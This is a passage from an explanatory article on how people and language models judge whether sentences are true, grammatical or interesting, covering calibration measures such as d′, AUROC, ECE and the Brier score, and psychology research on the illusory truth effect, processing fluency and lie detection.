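# How people and language models judge whether text is true, well formed, interesting or well written

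## What is a good judgement of a sentence, and how is it measured?

People can usually say whether a sentence they read is true, whether it is good English, and whether it was worth reading. Psychologists have collected these judgements, and people's confidence in them, since the nineteenth century. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now make the same kinds of judgement, and researchers ask people and models to judge the same sentences. Comparing their answers requires a standard for whether each judgement is right and a way to score many judgements together.

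The verdicts are separate, as four sentences about a river show:

- The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea.
- The Danube flow into the Black Sea.
- Several towns on the Danube have a post office.
- In dry summers the young Danube vanishes into the ground, and its water ends up in the Rhine.

The sentence about the Baltic is false but grammatical. "The Danube flow" is ungrammatical, but any reader can work out its claim, which is true. The sentence about post offices is true, well formed and dull. The one about the vanishing river is also true and well formed, and most readers will find it the most interesting of the four.

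### What makes a verdict right

A judgement of whether a sentence is true is good if it matches the facts. "The Danube ends in the Black Sea" is true whatever anybody thinks. In practice, researchers score judgements against an answer key, which can be incomplete. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) put trivia questions to three small language models, had a program grade the answers, and then checked 1,200 of the grades by hand. The program had marked 30 per cent of the right answers as wrong, mostly because the key did not list the model's wording.

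Whether a sentence is good English depends on its speakers rather than on the facts it describes. "The Danube flow" is bad English because speakers of English reject it, and it would become good English if enough of them started saying it. Linguists therefore speak of acceptability, meaning how natural and well formed a sentence seems to speakers, and the standard is the speakers' agreement. Interest and writing quality are judged by agreement among readers, which is looser. A postal historian may enjoy the sentence about post offices without being mistaken.

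A judge who attaches probabilities to verdicts is calibrated if confidence matches accuracy. For example, of the claims to which the judge gives 80 per cent, 80 per cent are true. We can check this for truth by looking up the claims and counting how many are true. We can't look up whether a sentence is interesting, so "80 per cent sure that this sentence is interesting" is testable only as a forecast that a reader picked at random has an 80 per cent chance of calling it interesting. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adopts this target for every task on which competent people disagree.

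Many researchers take a majority vote instead and treat the winner as the right answer. This makes even a perfect forecaster look badly calibrated. Suppose that 60 readers in 100 call a sentence interesting. The perfect forecast is 60 per cent, but siding with the majority is always scored as correct, so a forecast of 60 per cent is scored as underconfident. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem with pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether one sentence followed from the other. A forecaster that reported the exact human shares had an average gap of 25 points between confidence and accuracy, while an ordinary trained model had a gap of 14, even though its probabilities were much further from the human shares. Correcting a model against majority labels can even move its probabilities further from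 people's judgements. In an artificial example by Tao and colleagues, a standard correction cut the gap from 3.3 points to 1.1 when measured against the majority, but widened it from 6.3 to 9.6 when measured against individual labels.

Models' ordinary confidence ratings do not seem to predict how much people will disagree. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' stated confidence about the politeness of 498 requests with the spread of scores among five human raters. No correlation exceeded 0.14 in size. Five raters measure disagreement only roughly, which pulls any correlation towards zero, but a strong link would probably still have shown.

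### The measures

The share of right verdicts is the obvious score, but it mixes two things. Suppose that two readers each see 100 true and 100 false statements. A cautious reader calls 80 of the true ones true, and 20 of the false ones. A trusting reader calls 93 of the true ones true, and 43 of the false ones. The cautious reader gets 160 right and the trusting reader only 150, yet they may be equally good at telling true from false. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates sensitivity (how well a judge tells true items from false ones) from response bias (a general leaning towards "true" or towards "false"). Its usual measure of sensitivity is

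d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true statements that the judge calls true, F is the share of false statements that the judge calls true, and z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Both readers have a d′ of about 1.7. They differ in bias alone.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence for true and for false statements follows two bell curves of equal width. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need this assumption, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

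The "items" may be true and false statements, or a judge's own right and wrong answers. In the second case, AUROC measures how well the judge's confidence tells the right answers from the wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who gets 60 per cent of questions right and gives 90 per cent confidence to every right answer and 80 per cent to every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, because every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one. But the person's overconfidence, which is average confidence minus average accuracy, is 26 points (86 minus 60).

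A judge who is too sure on some questions and too unsure on others can average out to no overconfidence at all. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this case. The researcher groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group regardless of its direction, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − confidence|

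Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report overconfidence alongside it. ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the judgements. More seriously, a judge can push ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

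ECE is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity. In one of Cacioli's comparisons, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a lower ECE than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral scored higher on a version of d′ for bell curves of unequal width (1.97 against 1.39). Cacioli concludes that Mistral was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is thin, because Llama had the higher AUROC on the same data (0.773 against 0.713), and Mistral's d′ fell to around 1.5 when Cacioli grouped the answers differently.

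The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule because judges get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Many researchers mistakenly use it to measure calibration.

### Three judges and 100 statements

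Take 100 statements, 50 of them true, and three judges who state for each one the probability that it is true.

Judge A says 50 per cent to everything. Every gap is 0.5, so the Brier score is 0.25.

Judge B gives a 90 per cent chance of being true to 50 of the 100 statements and a 10 per cent chance to the rest. Of the first 50, 40 are true, and of the rest, 10 are true, so B leans the right way on 80 statements. The gap is 0.1 on those 80 and 0.9 on the other 20, which makes the score (80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.17.

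Judge C sorts the statements the same way B does but gives each a probability of either 80 or 20 per cent. C's score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) ÷ 100 = 0.16.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits the average squared gap in two steps. If the judge gives every statement in a group the probability p, and a share q of them is true, the group's average squared gap is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). For B's statements at 90 per cent this is 0.01 + 0.16, and the group at 10 per cent gives the same. The 0.01 is calibration error, which comes from saying 90 where 80 was correct. The second step splits the 0.16. If m is the share of true statements in the whole set, the average of q(1 − q) over the groups equals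 m(1 − m) minus the average of (q − m)², which here is 0.25 − 0.09. The 0.25 is base uncertainty, the score of somebody who knows only that half of the statements are true. The 0.09 is discrimination, the amount subtracted for sorting statements into groups that differ in how often they are true.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
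| Base uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | **0.25** | **0.17** | **0.16** |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Judge A gives every statement a 50 per cent chance of being true. It is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a listener tell true statements from false ones. Judge B is overconfident by ten percentage points but has a much lower (better) Brier score than A, so a lower Brier score doesn't always mean better calibration.

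*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of this confusion. It ranks 15 language models by Brier score on 200 multiple-choice questions and takes lower scores to mean better calibration. Its own baseline is somebody who guesses among four options and gives 25 per cent confidence each time. That guesser is perfectly calibrated and has an expected score of 0.1875. Ten of the models scored lower, but they can't have been better calibrated.

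Base uncertainty is a further problem for their ranking, because the outcome is whether the judge's own answer was right, so it changes with the judge's accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 per cent correctly and scored 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, answered 70.5 per cent correctly and scored 0.105. But base uncertainty was 0.143 for the model and 0.208 for the human, so the human's confidence ratings brought the score down from base uncertainty by 0.103, and the model's by only 0.040. The nearly equal scores hid this large difference, though one volunteer can't represent people in general.

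Calibration error is just as misleading when used alone. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for correcting image classifiers' probabilities that had looked excellent by this measure. On a test with 100 classes of image, the method cut calibration error by more than 90 per cent, but it also made the classifiers much more like Judge A, and the share of images they labelled correctly fell from 77.5 to 48.3 per cent.

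One also cannot compare Brier scores across different sets of statements. If 90 statements in 100 are true, a judge who says 90 per cent to all of them scores 0.09, far better than Judge C, without distinguishing true statements from false ones. In simulations in Hoessly's *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025), forecasts of osteoporosis that were ten points too high scored 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking scored 0.168. The osteoporosis forecasts scored better because osteoporosis is rare, so its base uncertainty is small.

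### How to get a verdict from a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of a text, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal activations, in a stack of layers. It uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. After "The Danube flows into the Black", a good model gives "Sea" nearly all of the probability. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. The result is a base model. Post-training then makes it an assistant. The model learns to imitate example dialogues, and developers adjust it towards the answers that people or other models prefer. It still produces a probability for each token, but these probabilities now reflect the kind of answer it was post-trained to give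 as well as the text it first learned to predict. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, post-training tends to harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

Researchers can measure a model's judgement of a sentence by its string probability, the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" gets a higher product than the version with "flow", researchers treat the grammatical sentence as the model's choice. Long sentences get tiny products (ten tokens at one half each come to less than one in a thousand), so researchers often correct for length. Correcting for wording is harder. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but the model divides its probability between them because they are different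 strings. A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence, such as "80 per cent". This works with any chatbot and matches what users see, though the number changes with the phrasing of the request. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as truth from the model's activations.

These methods can disagree about the same model and the same sentence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token probabilities do not explain stated confidence. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six base models on true and false statements, some containing "not". Probes separated the true statements from the false almost perfectly in every model, but several models did poorly when asked which were true. A researcher using only the answers would have greatly underestimated those models'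 sensitivity.

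## What do people go by when a sentence seems true?

People who read that an octopus has three hearts seldom look it up, but they usually have an opinion about whether it is true. Brashier and Marsh, in *Judging Truth*, trace such opinions to three sources. People expect claims to be true, because most of the claims they meet are. They treat feelings as evidence, especially processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to take in. They also compare the claim with their memories of the facts and of who told them. Relying on any of these sources makes people more accurate on the whole, but each also leads to its own mistakes. For example, an octopus does have three hearts, but the claim feels false to many people, probably because it doesn't fit what they know about other animals.

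### The expectation of truth

People who know nothing about a subject still lean slightly towards "true". In Brashier and Marsh's experiments, ratings of obscure claims that participants had never seen averaged 0.30 points above the middle of a six-point scale. A bigger lean would be justified, because so much of everyday talk is true. But experimenters usually tell participants that some statements are false, which gives participants a reason to be cautious.

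The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a stronger explanation, that a person must first accept a claim to understand it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues showed people supposed translations of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A monishna is a star". The researchers then labelled the translation as true or false, and sometimes interrupted participants with a tone just afterwards. Interrupted participants tended to remember false translations as true, but not true ones as false. Gilbert's theory predicts these one-sided errors, but there is also a simpler explanation. Participants would make the same errors if they forgot the label and guessed "true" because most statements are true.

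Pictures can strengthen people's tendency to believe a claim. People were more likely to believe that the first windmills were built in Persia if they saw a photo of a windmill next to the claim, although the photo was no evidence for it. Brashier and Marsh attribute this to the expectation of truth, since most things people see are real. Processing fluency may explain it just as well, because a photo of a windmill makes the sentence easier to imagine. But a picture of a lizard next to a claim about thermometers made people lean towards "false".

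### Why a repeated claim seems truer

Schwarz (2018) writes in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* that people evaluating a claim consider whether it fits what they already know, is coherent, is supported by evidence, is accepted by other people and comes from a credible source. They can work through these questions carefully or go by how easily they process the claim. Relying on ease often works, because coherent and familiar claims are easier to process. But people are much more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause, and a sentence can also feel easy because the print is clear or because the reader saw it an hour ago.

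Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino discovered in 1977 that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists now call the illusory truth effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the 1977 experiment. Participants judged plausible statements in three sessions, weeks apart. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", though it is a rodent). The second and third sessions mixed statements from earlier sessions with new ones. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, as much for the false statements as for the true ones.

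Researchers usually report the size of the effect in standard deviations of the ratings. In 2010 Dechêne and colleagues combined the results of 51 studies. Repeated statements scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than new statements in the same session, and 0.39 higher than the same statements had scored when first shown. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) analysed 182 studies with about 31,000 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37. With the spread of ratings in Hassan and Barber's first experiment, that would be about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

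The effect of repetition on belief depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 when the first task had nothing to do with truth, such as rating how interesting the statement was, but only 0.10 when people rated its truth straight away. If something indicated at first that the statement was false, people later believed it slightly less than a new one. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

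Most experiments repeat a statement three times at most, whereas advertisers and politicians repeat themselves far more. Hassan and Barber therefore had 51 people rate how interesting they found some obscure but true statements, which appeared up to nine times each. A week later the same people rated the truth of these statements and of new ones, from 1 to 6. A second experiment, with 57 people, went up to 27 exposures. The average truth ratings were:

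| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, one exposure added 0.62 points and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber call the curve logarithmic, which means roughly that each doubling of the exposures adds the same amount. A logarithmic curve did fit better than a straight line, but the averages flatten even faster. The best-fitting logarithmic curve through the five averages rises by only about 0.23 points at the first exposure, compared with the measured 0.62. Hassan and Barber found no statistically reliable gains beyond nine exposures, so belief may level off. Repetition can also lower belief. When Koch and Zerback repeated a claim up to seven times within a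 newspaper interview, readers believed it less because they began to suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them.

Repetition may make even absurd claims seem truer. Brashier and Marsh give "The Earth is a perfect square" as a possible case, although Ye and colleagues note that experiments with extremely implausible statements have not reliably found an effect. A real effect would be hard to detect with such statements. Suppose people's sense of a claim's truth follows a bell curve, they answer "true" when it passes a threshold, and repetition moves the whole curve up by a fifth of a standard deviation. A claim that half of people accept when it is new would then gain about eight percentage points, while one that only 2 per cent accept would gain about one, because nearly everybody would still be far below the threshold.

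If repetition makes every claim more plausible by the same amount, its visible effect should be largest for claims that half of people accept and shrink towards both extremes. When some 500 people judged 80 claims ranging from the absurd to the obvious, the effect peaked at claims that 53 per cent accepted, which is not significantly different from half. This supports an equal increase only on average, because a claim that most people find absurd may seem plausible to a few, who could account for much of its gain.

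The usual explanation for all this is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. If that is right, statements that are easier to process for reasons other than repetition should also seem truer, and sometimes they do. People find "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than the same saying ending in "unmasks", which doesn't rhyme. They have also rated statements in high-contrast print as truer than statements in faint print, but Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, describe the results of such experiments as mixed.

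*Illusory implications* sets out a rival explanation, suggested by Gilbert's theory, that people believed the statement when they first read it. One finding in Brashier and Marsh's review counts against this. People who had read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open were more inclined, a week later, to believe that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed. If they had believed and remembered the first statement, they should have rejected the second. More likely, they had forgotten the details, and the combination of crocodiles and sleep felt familiar. Udry and Barber argue instead that repetition raises belief only when the repeated statement keeps its meaning.

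### Does knowing the answer protect people?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised the truth ratings of false statements even among people who knew the right answer. Participants rated new and repeated statements, some of which contradicted well-known facts ("Newton proposed the theory of relativity"), and then took a test that showed which of the facts each person knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

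Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how this happens. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory and, with probability K, finds the answer and gives it. If the search fails, the person goes by ease with probability F and says "true". Otherwise the person guesses, and says "true" with probability G. In the fluency-first model, ease comes before memory. With probability F the person says "true" without consulting memory at all, and only otherwise searches for the answer and, if necessary, guesses. The chance of calling a false statement true is therefore:

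Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

For example, let K be 0.6 and G be 0.5, and let F be 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones. The models then predict these shares of "true" answers:

| | True statements | False statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, either model | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 84% | 24% | 60 points |
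| Repeated, fluency first | 84% | 36% | 48 points |

If people consult their knowledge before fluency, repetition changes only their response bias, not how well they tell true from false. If they rely on fluency first, repetition also makes them worse at telling true from false. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not, so they concluded that people sometimes neglect what they know.

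The argument has recently resumed. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) returns to the fluency-first model, and Schmidt and Heck tested both models in three new experiments. They also noted that both models assume people recognise truths and falsehoods equally well, which may have put the knowledge-first model at a disadvantage. Someone may be sure that the Pacific is the largest ocean and still hesitate over a sentence that says the Atlantic is. If people recognise fewer falsehoods than truths, they have to guess about more of the falsehoods, so repetition will raise belief in falsehoods more than in truths without overriding knowledge. When Schmidt and Heck allowed for this, the knowledge-first model fitted the 2015 data well. By its estimate, participants had recognised 68 per cent of the well-known truths but only 26 per cent of the corresponding falsehoods.

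The new experiments had 618 participants. Schmidt and Heck told some that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. This changes how people guess, which makes the models easier to tell apart. The fluency-first model fitted the results of all three experiments. The original knowledge-first model failed in two of them, but the revised version passed the test that Schmidt and Heck had set in advance. In an analysis that allowed for differences between participants, the revised version did better in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model did better in the third. The fluency-first model has a slight lead overall, but the question remains open.

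It is also unclear what F measures. In the third experiment, the fluency-first model estimated F for repeated statements at 0.08 among people who thought a quarter of the statements were true, and at 0.26 among people who thought three quarters were. Information about the share of true statements cannot make a sentence easier to read, but it may make people more willing to treat ease as a sign of truth. If so, F reflects both how easy a sentence feels to read and how much people trust that feeling.

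The claim that "knowledge does not protect" is too strong, whichever model is correct. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, participants who expected three quarters of the statements to be true accepted 29 per cent of new falsehoods on well-known matters. Repetition raised this to 44 per cent, but they accepted 52 per cent of new falsehoods on obscure matters. In every group in all three experiments, people accepted repeated falsehoods on well-known matters less often than new falsehoods on obscure ones, so knowledge lowered belief in falsehoods by more than a repetition raised it.

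People can also learn to make better use of what they know. In an experiment by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, participants who judged a statement's truth when they first encountered it showed no illusory truth effect later, but only if they knew the relevant fact. Older adults seem to consult their knowledge without being prompted. They rejected "Deer meat is called veal" even after repetition, although repeated claims about obscure matters misled them about as much as they did young adults.

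### Is it reasonable to trust ease?

In a typical experiment, the ease that comes from repetition is worthless as evidence, because the experimenter repeats true and false statements equally often. Outside the laboratory it may be worth something. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, analyse its value with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a statement is true if it feels easy:

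P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

If 60 of 100 true statements and 40 of 100 false ones feel easy, an easy statement has a 60 per cent chance of being true. If the rates are reversed, the chance is 40 per cent, and ease is a sign of falsehood. If true and false statements feel easy equally often, ease carries no information about whether a statement is true.

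Reber and Unkelbach conclude that ease is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. Suppose somebody has met 60 of the 100 true statements and 20 of the 100 false ones, and that familiar statements feel easy 80 per cent of the time and unfamiliar ones 30 per cent. Then 60 of the true statements feel easy (48 familiar and 12 unfamiliar), and so do 40 of the false ones (16 familiar and 24 unfamiliar), which are the rates in the first example. Somebody who had met 20 of the true statements and 60 of the false ones would get the opposite rates, and would be right to distrust the feeling of ease.

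Ease can sometimes be a useful guide to truth even when most of what people hear is false. Brashier and Marsh point out that a fact has one true version and many possible false ones. Suppose 40 people in 100 correctly name Buenos Aires as the capital of Argentina, and the other 60 divide evenly between La Paz, Lima and Montevideo. A listener hears more wrong answers than right ones, but hears "Buenos Aires" twice as often as any other city. Ease misleads when many people make the same mistake, such as believing that a camel's hump stores water, because the false version is then more familiar.

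Even where easy statements are more likely to be true, ease is only weak evidence. At the rates in the example, it multiplies the odds that a statement is true by one and a half. If 80 per cent of a source's claims are true, an easy claim from that source has an 86 per cent chance of being true, and one that doesn't feel easy still has a 73 per cent chance. Somebody who is 95 per cent sure that a claim is false should raise its chance of being true only from 5 to about 7 per cent on finding it easy. Bayes' rule justifies letting ease decide when people have no idea whether a claim is true, but it doesn't justify saying "true" without consulting memory, as people do in the fluency-first model.

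The rule also doesn't justify counting the same evidence twice. Rereading a sentence makes it easier to process, but the reader learns nothing new about whether it is true unless the second occurrence comes from an independent source. People often have the information they need to correct for this. According to Brashier and Marsh, participants recognise more than 90 per cent of the statements they saw earlier in an experiment, but still rate them as truer.

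### Learning what ease means

If people trust ease because it has gone together with truth in their experience, different experience should change how they interpret it. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this with statements in colours that were easier or harder to read. Participants received feedback on their judgements during training, and for some of them the easier-to-read statements tended to be false and the harder-to-read ones true. These participants came to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In a further experiment, people who had learned this from colours also applied it to ease that came from a different source.

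These results make it unlikely that ease has a fixed link to belief. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl separate the automatic effect of repetition, which makes a statement easier to process, from what people conclude from that ease, which is not automatic and depends on what ease has meant in their experience. A simpler theory holds that easy processing is pleasant and that people judge whatever pleases them more favourably. This theory has trouble explaining why, in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, repetition made information seem more fake as well as more true, since seeming fake is not a favourable judgement.

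The reversal is harder to produce with repetition than with colours. In later experiments, people were slower to learn that ease meant falsehood when the ease came from repetition, and those who had learned it from colours did not apply it to repeated statements. This may be because people have heard true things repeated all their lives, but have rarely been able to tell from the colour of print whether something is true.

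## How accurate are people's judgements of truth, and do they know it?

People are fairly good at telling true news headlines from false ones, but barely better than chance at telling whether a stranger is lying. They lean towards doubting headlines and believing strangers.

### News headlines

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles. The 194,438 participants, from 40 countries, rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations.

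Pfänder and Altay calculated the standard deviation by averaging the variance of the ratings of true news and the variance of the ratings of false news, then taking the square root. They treated each rating of each headline as one observation, so the gap between the average ratings of true and false news is 1.12 standard deviations of single ratings. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random rating of a true headline would be higher than a random rating of a false one 79 per cent of the time. Somebody who called every headline rated above the best cut-off true, and the rest false, would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

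In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 256,337 yes-or-no judgements of truth from 31 American experiments and found that 68 per cent were correct.

Pfänder and Altay also found a lean towards disbelief of 0.32 standard deviations. They measured how far ratings of true news fell below the top of the scale, and subtracted how far ratings of false news rose above the bottom. This difference is twice the distance between the average rating and the middle of the scale, so the average rating was only 0.16 standard deviations below the middle. Sultan and colleagues found no overall lean, though participants leaned towards belief in some experiments and towards disbelief in others.

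### Lies told by strangers

In a typical lie-detection experiment, about 40 people watch or listen to 16 strangers, who each make one statement lasting less than a minute. Half of the statements are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but just under 48 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe the speakers.

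Bond and DePaulo put the difference between ratings of truths and lies at about 0.4 standard deviations. This isn't directly comparable with the 1.12 for news because, where possible, they used the standard deviation between judges, each of whom had usually rated many statements, and averages vary less than single ratings. The measure d′ from signal detection theory allows a fairer comparison. The average hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 0.9 for Sultan and colleagues' headlines and about 0.2 for strangers' lies.

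Few people, if any, seem to have a special gift for catching liars. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual judges. The best scored about 75 per cent, no more than the luckiest guesser would have, and experienced judges did no better than novices. On a test of 16 statements, about one guesser in 26 would score at least 75 per cent.

People also overestimate how easily others can tell whether they are lying. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded one true and one false video about a news event. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67 per cent of the time and the false ones 51 per cent, but viewers could hardly tell the difference.

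### Why do people believe strangers but doubt headlines?

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people lean towards belief because they assume others are honest, and don't even consider that someone might be lying unless something triggers suspicion. Levine considers this assumption useful, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. Even when Levine and a colleague made participants suspicious in an early experiment, the participants leaned towards belief.

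A lean towards belief makes people more accurate when most statements are honest. With Bond and DePaulo's averages, expected accuracy is

accuracy = share of truths × 0.61 + share of lies × 0.48

The formula gives an accuracy of 54 per cent when half of the statements are lies and 60 per cent when a tenth are. Somebody who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time in the second case. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments, and accuracy rose with the share of truths as predicted. This shows that leaning towards belief makes people more accurate when they are judging honest people. It doesn't show why they lean that way, because the formula works for anybody who recognises truths more often than lies, whatever the reason.

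Street (2015), in *ALIED*, proposes a rival theory that people make an informed guess. When a speaker gives few clues, listeners rely on what they know about the situation, such as how often people lie in it. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, acknowledge that the two theories make many of the same predictions. Street's theory is easier to apply to news, because many people distrust journalists and would expect a good share of headlines to be false.

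Several experiments have tested whether expectations produce the lean. In Schmidt and Heck's trivia experiments, described above, telling people what share of the statements was true changed how they guessed. The evidence for news is weaker. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, showed 2,735 Americans sets of headlines that were between 17 and 83 per cent false. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, but it is doubtful whether they also became more sceptical of individual headlines. The 2023 preprint had "fuels skepticism in news judgment" in its title, where the published version has "fuels overconfidence". Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, concludes from another large experiment that people can come to believe false news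 as a by-product of adapting sensibly to news that is mostly true.

The format of the task also seems to matter. In Pfänder and Altay's data, the lean towards disbelief was 0.23 for plain headlines and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an introductory sentence, as on Facebook. It was 0.51 on four-point scales and close to zero on seven-point scales. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so the format may not be the cause.

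The evidence on politics is stronger, because the same experiments included headlines that suited participants' politics and others that didn't. People showed no reliable lean on the headlines that suited their politics, but leaned towards disbelief by 0.58 on the others. They told true from false about equally well in both cases. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, found something similar when 19,037 people in 19 countries judged ten claims about the war in Ukraine. Participants, most of whom sided with Ukraine, leaned strongly towards "false" on claims that favoured Russia and hardly at all on claims that went against it. They also told true from false less well than people usually do with headlines, with an average AUROC of 0.615.

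The choice of headlines may matter most. Researchers usually take false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, so participants see falsehoods that somebody thought worth refuting. Three of the papers in Pfänder and Altay's review instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. The 10,170 American participants in those papers were worse than average at telling true from false, and they leaned towards belief. The lean towards disbelief may therefore result largely from how researchers pick headlines, and the 1.12 probably overstates how well people judge everyday news.

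*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that hurrying people made them less accurate at judging headlines but no more inclined to say "true". If people believe headlines at first and doubt them only on reflection, as Gilbert's theory suggests, hurrying should have made them more trusting.

### How sure people are

People who judge whether someone is lying have little idea how accurate they are. *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found a correlation of only 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Confident judges were more inclined to believe what they heard, whether or not it was true.

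Most research on confidence uses general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Participants choose one and state the probability that they are right, from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent. In *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) used this method with questions that varied widely in difficulty. In one experiment, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was 68 per cent. When people predicted from market reports whether shares would rise or fall, they were right 47 per cent of the time, and their average confidence was 65 per cent.

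Overconfidence shrank as the questions got easier. It disappeared when people got about 80 per cent right, and on still easier questions they were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect.

People are often wrong even when they feel certain. In *Knowing with certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to express confidence in their answers as odds instead of percentages. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should have been right 99 per cent of the time, but only about 73 per cent were. Many participants were willing to bet money on their odds.

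### Is the hard-easy effect a bias?

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued in *Simultaneous over- and underconfidence* that random error in people's confidence could produce much the same results as the obvious cause, which is that people misjudge what they know.

Suppose Anna takes a quiz with equal numbers of hard, medium and easy questions. She has a 60 per cent chance of getting a hard question right, 70 per cent for a medium one and 80 per cent for an easy one. Her impression of her chances is sometimes exactly right, but equally often it is ten points too low or ten points too high.

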